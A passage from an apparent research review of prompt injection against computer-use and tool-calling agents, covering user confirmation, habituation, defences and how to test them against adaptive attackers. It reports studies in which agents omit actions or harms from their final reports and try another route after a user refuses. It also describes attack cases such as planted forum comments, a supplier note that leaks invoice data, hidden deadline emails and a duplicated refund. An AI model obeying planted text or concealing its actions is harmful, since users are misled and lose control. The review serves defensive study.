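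II-Bench changes the type of action along with the severity, so its high rates are better evidence that agents accept extra steps in an installation guide than that they accept them because the steps are harmless. StakeBench's test of distance covers only one kind of purchase. A cleaner experiment would use one agent and one scoring rule and vary severity and fit independently, with the same number of cases for each of the four combinations.

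## Why people approve or overlook injected actions

Even if an injection misleads an agent, the user might notice the planted text on the page, refuse when the agent asks for permission, or spot something odd in the agent's final report. The table shows these moments in the photo-tool example, where a stranger's comment leads the agent to create an unnecessary file.

| Moment | What the user sees | What the user lacks |
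|---|---|---|
| Looking at the page | A thread in which one comment says the installation needs an extra file | Knowledge of the software, and any sign of which comments the agent will act on |
| Answering a confirmation request | A question about creating a file in Documents | The fact that the idea came from a stranger |
| Reading the final report | A message that the photo tool is ready | Any mention of the file or the comment |

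Creating a file is so ordinary that a user who sees only the agent's question will probably assume the installation needs it. The most useful missing fact is that a stranger asked for the file, since knowing this would give the user a reason to check. The agent also writes the question after reading the attacker's comment, so it may repeat the attacker's explanation as its own.

### Looking at the page

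*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025) compared how people and agents handle manipulated web pages. The researchers took 39 tasks from 19 real websites, such as booking flights and filling in government forms, and made six altered versions of each page, for 234 pages. Six agents attempted all of them. Each of 39 people recruited online did six tasks by hand, with a different attack in each.

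One attack, fine-print injection, hid commands in a privacy policy that popped up during the task. The policy also gave a false reason for collecting sensitive data that the task did not need. The attack succeeded against an agent if the agent carried out the planted command, and against a person if they agreed to the policy and then entered the data. Of the 39 people, 38 agreed and 35 entered the data.

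Another attack added a field for inappropriate data to the form, with no policy to justify it. Comparing the two attacks roughly shows how much the fine print contributed. Each rate is based on 39 cases.

| Who did the task | Fine print | Extra field only |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 18% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 26% |
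| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 77% |
| People | 90% | 74% |

The success rate was more than 40 percentage points higher with the fine print for Llama, GPT-4o and DeepSeek. The gap was only about 15 points for Gemini and for people, most of whom filled in the extra field anyway. Claude did no worse with the fine print than without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents give too much weight to text that people skim, while people agree to policies out of habit. Operator's rates were low partly because it completed only 19 of the 39 fine-print tasks. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about current agents.

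The rate for people may be higher than it would be in real life, because participants entered an invented person's details and had nothing to lose. They had instructions to avoid privacy violations, but still missed the problem. The attacker in this study also controls the page, unlike someone who can only post a comment. The results suggest that people often overlook text planted in a policy, but they might pay more attention to a forum comment.

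These people were using the pages themselves, and someone supervising an agent may look at even less of the page. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this in a study with 22 participants. The pages contained dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a preselected box that shares their data. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised eight recorded runs by the agent Operator. They approved Operator's actions by letting the recording continue and rejected them by skipping the task.

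Supervised runs of Operator avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. But supervisors reported noticing slightly fewer dark patterns. Several looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen, and 13 had to guess why it made a choice. The improvement may come as much from Operator as from the supervision, because Operator was the most resistant of the six agents that Tang and colleagues had tested.

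Supervisors failed mostly on the five tasks in which Operator, working alone, had stopped to ask its user. In those tasks, supervised runs avoided the manipulation 25 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the task, with about 11 people per task. In the other 11 tasks, they avoided it at least 90 percent of the time.

### Approving low-harm injections

*Invisible Ink Threats* directly tested user confirmation with some of the low-harm injections from II-Bench. Its test environment, HITLCUA, lets an agent stop and ask a simulated user, a language model playing a novice, whether to proceed. The table gives attack success rates with and without this user, how often the agent asked, and how often the user approved.

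| Model and platform | ASR without user | ASR with user | Agent asked | User approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, forum | 21.2% | 42.4% | 36.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.1, ownCloud | 42.4% | 50.0% | 72.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, forum | 48.5% | 51.5% | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, ownCloud | 66.7% | 72.7% | 63.6% | 76.5% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo, forum | 42.4% | 51.5% | 57.6% | 78.3% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo, ownCloud | 78.8% | 87.9% | 57.6% | 73.5% |
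| MiniMax-M3, forum | 45.5% | 48.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% |
| MiniMax-M3, ownCloud | 63.6% | 66.7% | 60.6% | 74.4% |

Attack success rose in all eight comparisons, by 7.8 percentage points on average. The researchers conclude that confirmation amplifies these attacks because the user's approval makes the agent more willing to continue. This is plausible because once the user approves an action, the agent has a legitimate instruction to carry it out, even if an attacker suggested it.

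The samples are too small to establish this. Most of the percentages are consistent with 33 cases, so three of the eight increases are only one extra success each. GPT-5.1's rate on the forum doubled, from seven successes to 14, but the Wilson intervals overlap (about 11 to 38 percent without a user and 27 to 59 percent with one). Excluding that comparison, the average increase is 5.8 percentage points.

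The design may also have favoured an increase. The researchers chose models and platforms on which attacks had succeeded comparatively rarely. Some of those low rates were probably due to chance, so new runs might have produced higher ones even without a user. The scoring also counts an intention to act as a success, and an agent that asks permission for an injected action has arguably shown that intention. If such requests counted as successes, the rate could rise even when the user refused.

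As a check on the simulated user, three people without expertise reviewed the same requests and approved 77.1, 68.5 and 74.3 percent of them. These rates are close to most of the simulated ones, but three people can't represent users in general. The study also doesn't report how often anyone approved legitimate requests, so a high approval rate might reflect a habit of approving everything.

Even so, confirmation clearly did little to stop these attacks. If each case involves at most one request, the share of cases in which the user could block an action is:

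```
share blocked = share in which the agent asks × share of requests refused
```

On the forum, this is about 6 percent for GPT-5.1 (0.364 × 0.167) and about 28 percent for MiniMax-M3, the highest figure. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence that confirmation did not help here than that confirmation makes attacks worse.

### What the request leaves out

People make better decisions when a confirmation request contains more evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who reviewed requests from agents that handle email, documents and purchasing.

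In one example, a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice entries into a file, and the agent then asks the user to approve sending that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't detect the problem without knowing what went into the file. Many multi-step injections are similarly hard to detect because the final request doesn't show the earlier steps.

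Each volunteer used one of four kinds of request and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the request shows | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
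| The same information, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version, the user reads, for instance, that the attachment contains individual invoice entries and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor, but not whether this breaks the instructions. Participants approved fewer unsafe actions with this version than with the log, but the difference is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, participants approved seven of 30 unsafe actions with each version.

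The new display shows where the data came from but not where the instruction came from. In the invoice example, it reveals what is in the attachment but not that a supplier's note told the agent to put it there. For a low-harm injection, the data may not matter at all. Starring a repository sends no private file, so it would be more useful to tell the user that the instruction came from a comment. Hossain and colleagues did not test an approval request that identifies the source of the instruction.

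Their participants also knew that they were there to judge requests, and half of those requests were unsafe. Real users see far fewer attacks, and few would keep reviewing requests the way the volunteers did. If they did, and one request in 1,000 came from an injection, a user shown the short description would have a 45 percent chance of stopping the injected request, but would also reject about 83 legitimate ones and spend around four and a half hours answering. With the most informative version, the chance would rise to 76 percent, but the user would reject about 142 legitimate requests and spend more than nine hours.

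### How approval becomes a habit

Many users respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had turned on a mode that allows everything. Some users accept this risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request gave the user too little information. For instance, a command to run a setup script can look routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

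Users who leave approval requests on may pay less attention over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each reviewer's history to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between the earliest tenth of their reviews and the latest. Approval of code written by people declined over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

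Better code could explain some of this, because developers updated the agents during the study. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, but they think habit is the more likely explanation, since the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. The median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because of a growing backlog than because reviewers were reading carefully.

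The effect may differ in size for GUI agents, because approving an action takes seconds while code review can take hours, but the pressure is similar. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. A product that treats past approvals as evidence of what its user wants may therefore misread them.

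Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One practitioner in that study turned down several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. They couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set. An agent pursuing an attacker's goal might likewise return with a different request, which the user might then approve.

### What confirmation can stop

Asking users to confirm an action works best when they can judge it without knowing what led to it. A user who asked for help installing a program knows they did not ask to send anyone $5,000 or delete their photos. They only need to see the proposed action to refuse it, and refusing prevents damage they might not be able to undo.

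The volunteers' decisions give some support for this. With the two most informative versions of the request, they approved 17 of 80 unsafe actions (21 percent) when the problem was visible in the action itself, such as a prohibited recipient, and 51 of 160 (32 percent) when they had to connect the action to earlier steps. Even with the shortest request, they refused 45 percent of unsafe actions overall, although they may have been more suspicious than ordinary users.

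The RedTeamCUA results also suggest that pausing for user approval can be valuable. Attacks on Operator succeeded about four times as often when the user approved everything as when a pause counted as a failed attack. The actual benefit depends on how often people refuse.

*Invisible Ink Threats* claims that user confirmation can completely resolve most attacks like those in RedTeamCUA. The study doesn't test this claim, and the volunteers' mistakes make it doubtful. But its attacks were meant to look harmless, so the experiment provides little evidence against asking users to confirm payments, deletions or messages to strangers. In Tang and colleagues' study, participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked about it, for example before placing an order. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests reserving stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse, which would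 also give users fewer strong warnings to ignore.

### Reading the final report

If the agent never asks for approval, the user's next chance to notice an injection is the agent's final report. That report could truthfully say the photo tool is ready and leave out the extra file. An agent that had accepted the file as part of the installation would have little reason to mention it.

Some injections also change what the agent tells the user. In one scenario from the Gray Swan competition, which required attacks to stay hidden, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing message gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a list of other messages and may miss the deadline. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a compromised model may also invent a plausible explanation for what it did.

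Agents may also fail to mention harm when no attacker has told them to hide it. *SEAM* (2026) studies computer-use agents whose assigned task becomes harmful because of a fact that appears on the screen partway through. In its three sets of results, agents carried out the harmful action without telling the user in 76.7, 50.3 and 14.5 percent of runs, and carried it out and told the user in 1.3, 1.6 and 0.7 percent. In each set, agents disclosed the harm in less than 5 percent of the runs where they went ahead.

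Most agents keep a log of their actions, which would show a file being created or an email being marked as read. Dziemian and colleagues argue that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. They don't test this, but the invoice study offers some support. In its 12-step tasks, volunteers with the full log still approved 20 of 60 unsafe actions. A GUI agent can take many more steps than that, most of them clicks and screenshots. The log may also contain the planted comment without connecting it to the action that followed, so the user has to work out the cause.

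In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how often people notice that something is wrong with an agent's output. Each of the 303 participants used compromised agents for three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or replying to email. Five of the nine scenarios used indirect prompt injection, and the others involved tampering with the agent's memory or tools. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes.

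Participants noticed something in 8.6 percent of tasks when they had seen only a general warning at the start. The rate was 20.0 percent with a reminder beside every reply, and 25.0 percent with an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious. Across all three groups, 85 people (28 percent) noticed something at least once. Li and colleagues describe the 8.6 percent as a share of participants, but their other figures imply it is a share of tasks. They also give two conflicting sets of group sizes, which makes the comparison between warnings less certain.

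The alert helped most when participants could easily check the output. The rate rose from 6.3 percent with the general warning to 40 percent with the alert for cover letters, and from 9.8 to 50 percent for web searches. It reached only 15 percent for travel bookings and email. Each alert figure appears to cover only about 20 people. The alert also appeared when the output was suspicious, which a real system would first have to detect and might fail to do.

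Warnings can also reassure people. Among participants who missed the attack, those who saw reminders or alerts often said they trusted the agent more afterwards. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

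## What defences stop, what they cost and how they should be tested

Users often approve or overlook injected actions, so developers also build defences that don't rely on users. These work at different points between the planted text and the agent's action.

| Defence | What it inspects | How it stops an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nothing separately, because the protection is inside the model | The model ignores the planted instruction |
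| Detector | Incoming text or screenshots | It removes the content or ends the run |
| Action check | The next action, usually alongside the user's request | It blocks the action |
| Sequence check | The next action and everything that led to it | It blocks the action |
| Limits on data flow and permissions | Where information came from and what the agent may do with it | Software enforces fixed rules, whatever the model decides |

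A defence can lower the attack success rate by stopping the agent from working, so researchers also measure how many tasks the agent completes. They measure this without an attack to see how often the defence interferes with legitimate tasks, and under attack to see whether the agent can reject an injection and still finish its task.

### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Developers can train a model on examples of planted instructions and the right way to handle them. Meta-SecAlign, for instance, learns to produce replies that ignore an injection rather than replies that follow it. But the model may learn only what the training attacks look like.

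*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for tool-calling agents. The attacker's goal, the location of the text and the targeted tool stayed the same, but the new text looked like part of the job, and the agent could take several reasonable steps before doing anything wrong. The paper compared attack success rates against a trained model, a text detector and an action check.

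| Defence | Type | Original attacks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | Trained model | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | Text detector | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| TS-Guard | Action check | 8.3% | 54.2% |

Successful attacks against TS-Guard rose from four to 26, which left it barely better than no defence. A developer who tested any of these defences only with blunt commands would have overestimated it.

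Yang and colleagues propose CODEL, a defence that trains a model against changing attacks. In each round, a search program looks for injections that beat the current model, favouring those that take effect several turns after the model reads them. The model then trains on its failures, and the search repeats against the improved version.

The training reward has separate parts for safety and progress. Refusing an injection earns 2 points and carrying it out loses 8. A step that advances the user's task earns 1.2 points and a wasted step loses 2.5, so the model can't do well by refusing everything. Removing the progress reward lowered task completion under attack from 83.1 to 49.2 percent.

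The next table gives AgentDojo results for two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three repetitions. Completion under attack counts only runs in which the agent also avoided the injected action.

| Model and defence | ASR | Completion without attack | Completion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 36.4% | 63.2% | 43.2% |
| Qwen, Meta-SecAlign | 6.8% | 45.6% | 60.2% |
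| Qwen, PIGuard | 17.0% | 64.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen, TS-Guard | 8.3% | 58.3% | 45.8% |
| Qwen, CODEL | 4.2% | 77.9% | 83.1% |
| Llama, none | 18.9% | 72.7% | 67.9% |
| Llama, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 45.6% | 61.0% |
| Llama, PIGuard | 22.9% | 18.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama, TS-Guard | 3.4% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama, CODEL | 5.1% | 81.9% | 79.7% |

CODEL's clearest advantage is in how many tasks the agent completes. On Llama, Meta-SecAlign and TS-Guard both had lower attack success rates than CODEL, but with TS-Guard the agent completed no tasks under attack. The Qwen model trained with CODEL completed more tasks under attack than when not attacked, which is odd. The two rates probably cover different mixes of tasks.

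Yang and colleagues also tested CODEL on two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence. These attacks succeeded 8.1 and 12.4 percent of the time, two to three times the 4.2 percent in the table, compared with 18.9 and about 17.5 percent against Meta-SecAlign. Training against a changing attacker seems to reduce delayed and adaptive attacks but doesn't stop them all. The experiments used small tool-calling models and harmful goals, so they don't show whether the method would protect a GUI agent or teach it to refuse a low-harm request.

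### Detecting injections in text and screenshots

A detector inspects content before the agent acts on it. Detectors work best when the agent doesn't need instructions from outsiders, but many tasks depend on such instructions. AgentDyn, a benchmark for tool-calling agents, includes helpful instructions from outsiders. *ActGuard* (2026) compares several defences on AgentDyn, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent.

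| Defence | ASR | Completion under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.07% | 35.36% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text for the model | 48.21% | 35.18% |
| Tool Filter, which limits the available tools | 5.89% | 5.36% |
| ProtectAI, a trained text detector | 1.43% | 0.89% |

ProtectAI's attack success rate looks excellent until one sees that the agent finished almost nothing. Spotlighting preserved the agent's usefulness but stopped few attacks.

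Screenshots also may not contain the evidence a detector needs. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built pop-ups that look like ordinary website notices. The harm comes from where the button leads, and that address appears only in the page's code, so a detector that receives only the screenshot cannot check it. They also cite an earlier comparison, WAInjectBench, in which some detectors caught explicit instructions but largely failed when an attack contained none.

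Multi-step and low-harm injections are both hard for detectors to catch because each piece of text can look innocent by itself. Some detectors also receive the user's task, which should help them catch requests that are plainly irrelevant to it.

### Checking each action before it runs

An action check can assess whether the agent should take the next step, rather than how persuasive the planted text is. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this. It receives the user's request, the available tools, the earlier steps and the proposed action, and labels the action safe or unsafe.

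The guard's training examples come in groups that share the same history up to a risky moment. In one version the agent takes the unsafe action, in another it refuses, and in a third it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. A separate example uses the same tools for a legitimate task, so the guard can't just learn that certain tools are dangerous.

After initial training, the guard correctly recognised 91.1 percent of unsafe actions but only 69.3 percent of safe ones, so it blocked too many safe actions. Zheng and colleagues then gave more weight to whichever kind it was judging less accurately. This lowered its accuracy on unsafe actions to 86.4 percent and raised its accuracy on safe ones to 78.4 percent.

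With the finished guard protecting a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B agent, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.2 percent of the time and the agent completed 90.7 percent of the benign tasks. On AgentDyn, the figures were 9.3 and 66.7 percent. On average across the two benchmarks, the guard cut attack success by 77.3 percent and task completion by 2.8 percentage points. Completion of benign tasks fell much more on AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour, from 70.9 to 52.8 percent.

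StepGuard uses the earlier steps, so it has a better chance against multi-step attacks than a check that uses only the current action. But it checks whether actions are safe, and starring a repository is safe even if the user didn't want it, so StepGuard could miss an injection that causes this. Zheng and colleagues say their tests didn't cover adaptive adversaries.

DeAction, another action check for GUI agents, checks whether a proposed action fits the user's intent. If not, it gives the agent feedback so that it can correct the action. This could stop a low-harm action unrelated to the task, but an unnecessary package in an installation guide would be harder to recognise. Rong and colleagues found that a check can itself cause unwanted access if it opens files or links.

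### Checking how the agent reached an action

Some harmful actions look reasonable unless one checks why the agent is taking them. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, describe an agent that was processing refunds when it read planted text saying that an earlier refund had never reached the customer. The agent checked that the order, amount and payee matched genuine records, then paid $3,612.59 again. It finished the rest of its work and listed the payment in its report as a correction.

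The Path-Aligned Attribution auditor runs before any message or tool call that could have a lasting or external effect. It divides the action into parts, such as the recipient, the amount and the decision to pay, and traces each part to a source in the agent's history. It then checks whether the source only supplied information or also steered the decision. For example, the agent may need to copy an amount from a supplier's note, but it should not treat the note as authorization to pay.

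Agents constantly use content that outsiders can influence, so a rule that blocked every action affected by it would have stopped 84 to 100 percent of the legitimate actions in the study. The auditor blocks an action only if the influence is unwarranted and makes a material difference. This keeps false alarms down but may let minor unwanted actions through.

Liu and colleagues tested the auditor on recorded runs of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The runs included 479 successful multi-step attacks, each paired with a normal run of the same task, and contained 3,112 actions for the auditor to judge.

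| Auditor's model | Agent | Attack actions blocked | Other actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 86.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Codex | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | 88.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 67.9% | 14.0% |

ARGUS, the strongest competing defence that also used Sonnet 5, blocked fewer than half of the attack actions and 16 to 33 percent of the other actions. With Sonnet 5, Path-Aligned Attribution would still have interrupted 5 to 7 percent of the normal runs that took some lasting action, and withheld the finished result in 8 to 14 percent of all normal runs. With GPT-5.5, it would have interrupted 11 to 16 percent and withheld the result in 21 to 38 percent.

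False alarms could be more disruptive for a GUI agent than for Claude Code, because the chance of at least one grows with the number of actions reviewed. The normal Claude Code runs had fewer than three reviewed actions on average. If each reviewed action has an independent 6 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 17 percent over three actions and 71 percent over 20. A GUI agent may make dozens of clicks, and the click alone doesn't show whether it will open a menu or send a payment. An auditor would need a reliable way to pick out the few clicks that need review.

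These results come from replaying recordings, so they show where the auditor would have stepped in but not whether the agent would have recovered. The auditor also reads the attacker's text, but Liu and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at it, so its performance against an adaptive attacker is unknown.

### Limiting permissions and data flow

Permissions are the simplest limit that software can enforce without judging the text. Progent, for instance, applies a policy to an agent's tool calls. The policy blocks a forbidden action however the attacker words the request, but an attack that uses only permitted actions can still succeed. A strict policy might stop an agent from starring repositories, but the agent then couldn't star them for users who want it to.

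CaMeL, a design for tool-calling agents, also controls where information can go. One model plans the work and uses the tools but reads only trusted data. A second model reads untrusted data but can't act and can return only the type of answer requested, such as a date. The surrounding software tracks the origin of each value and blocks consequential actions that depend on untrusted data.

GUI agents are harder to divide this way, because one screenshot can show both a program's own buttons and a stranger's comment. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the trusted model write the whole plan before any model reads the screen, with branches for the situations the agent might meet. Planted text then can't add a step to the plan. But an attacker may be able to trick the model that reads the screen into choosing the wrong branch, for example one that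 takes the agent to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and show that it needs further defences.

Agents also complete many fewer tasks when they plan without seeing the screen. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) proposes SA-CUA, which shows the planning model only the parts of the screen that outsiders cannot change. The software starts with everything hidden, then uses the accessibility tree to uncover trusted areas such as menus and labels. It prevents the agent from clicking or typing anywhere else.

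In SA-CUA, a language model proposes rules for what to trust on each type of page. It sees only the page's structure, with the text removed so that planted words can't influence the proposal. A later check against the real text can only remove trust. In an earlier masking system, models labelled the untrusted areas directly, and Qwen3.8-27B left 44.1 percent of untrusted free text visible, while SA-CUA left none.

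The planner sometimes needs information from a hidden area. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post names one. The second model extracts the name, but the planner may see or use it only if it matches an expectation derived only from trusted sources, such as the planner's own knowledge of Python packages. Because the expectation is formed first, the text of the post can't influence it. An attacker can make the comparison fail, which delays or stops the task, but can't substitute a package of their choice.

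With Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA completed 86.2 percent of tasks adapted from RedTeamCUA, compared with 18.5 percent for Foerster and colleagues' design. Seip and colleagues report no successful attacks on SA-CUA, including in tests with false values of the expected type, which a simple restriction on answer type would let through.

This approach is the most promising against all three kinds of attack. The planner never reads the planted request, so it makes no difference how harmless the request looks, how many steps it has or how often the attacker rewrites it. The protection depends on correct labels, clear instructions from the user and a list of trusted sites and contacts that are actually trustworthy. It also covers only the agent's actions, and the agent may still include untrusted text in its final answer, so a dishonest review could mislead someone choosing a product.

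SA-CUA is likely to make agents less useful on tasks like the photo-tool one, where the user wants the agent to follow a stranger's installation command. SA-CUA would need an independent source to confirm the command. Such a source should exist for well-known software, but there may be none for an obscure program. The agent would then have to give up on a task that the user could have finished by trusting the forum.

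### What current products include

Finished products, including Google's and Anthropic's, combine several of these layers. Rong and colleagues encountered one of Anthropic's safeguards when they ran their GUI test of Conartist on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's service screened each new screenshot for prompt injection before the agent continued, and returned a refusal if it found something suspicious. Conartist still succeeded in 4 of 24 cases (16.67 percent), and the agent completed only 41.67 percent of the users' tasks. With so few cases, the 95 percent intervals are wide, at about 7 to 36 percent for attacks and 24 to 61 percent for completed tasks.

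When the planted comment contained an undisguised request, the agent completed none of the users' tasks. Refusing the whole screenshot prevents the attack, but it may also let anyone who can post such a comment stop the agent from working. Rong and colleagues did not run the same model without the screening, so the test doesn't show how many of the failures the screening caused.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have solved the problem, as their guidance for customers and developers shows.

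### Why the attacker should know the defence

A defence can perform well on a fixed set of attacks because nobody designed those attacks to beat it. Real attackers may be able to read about the defence, or buy the product and test attacks on it. Security engineers therefore expect a defence to work even when the attacker knows its design.

Many published defences have failed against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used automated searches, reinforcement learning and human guidance to get past 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules). Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences against indirect prompt injection and bypassed all of them. Both studies tested defences that work on text.

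Zhang and colleagues extended this kind of test to agents that read screens. Their 360 test pages use ten websites, six pop-up designs and three attacker goals: getting the agent to sign in, grant a permission or download a file. The attacker knows the defence's inputs, instructions and decision rules but not its weights, and can revise a pop-up for up to ten rounds using the defence's responses. An attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's goal before the defence raises an alarm.

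On average, the attacks succeeded 91.87 percent of the time across 10 defence setups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99 percent of the time across 11 setups for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The defences included detectors, action checks and warnings in the agent's instructions, but not data-flow limits like those in SA-CUA.

These results show that a low attack success rate with fixed pop-ups is poor evidence of protection against someone who can revise them. The averages don't describe the risk from an ordinary forum comment, because the attacker in these tests controls both the pop-up and the page behind it, and gets repeated feedback from the defended agent. Honest websites also ask visitors to sign in, so a defence that can't see the destination has little basis for telling a malicious request from a legitimate one.

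### What a sound test should include

A tester should give the attacker full knowledge of the defence's design and a stated number of attempts, then report the success rate after one attempt, after ten and so on. The attacker needs to develop new attacks against each defence, because attacks tuned to one may miss the weaknesses of another. If the defence uses a second model as a guard, the attacker should be allowed to attack it too.

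The attacker's goals should range from starring a repository to stealing a password, and should include some that fit the user's task and some that don't. Otherwise, a defence that recognises only dangerous actions could get a perfect score. Some attacks should also take several steps, with the harmful action coming well after the agent first reads the planted text.

For each run, the tester should record separately whether the attacker's goal was completed and whether the user's task was completed, so that both the joint success rate and the plain attack success rate can be calculated. The same agent should do the same tasks with and without the defence, and with and without an attack, to show how much the defence reduces task completion. It also helps to record how far each attack got, as Zhang and colleagues do by recording separately whether the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted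 with it and completed the attacker's goal.

Tests should include tasks, websites and types of attack that are new to the defence. Zheng and colleagues trained a version of StepGuard on only two sources of risk, including prompt injection, and tested it on six others. It judged 74.9 percent of those cases correctly, compared with 49.6 percent for the untrained model and 76.8 percent for a version trained on all eight sources. This result is encouraging, but all the cases came from one benchmark, and a new website or application could be a harder test.

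A test has to be large enough to detect the improvement claimed for the defence. Suppose a defence halves the attack success rate from 24 to 12 percent. A tester needs about 160 independent cases with the defence and 160 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level. Many GUI experiments have 50 or fewer cases. Running the same cases under both conditions can reduce the number needed, but repeated runs of a single task are not independent cases. Liu and colleagues account for this by resampling whole pairs of runs when they calculate confidence intervals, which keeps related actions together.
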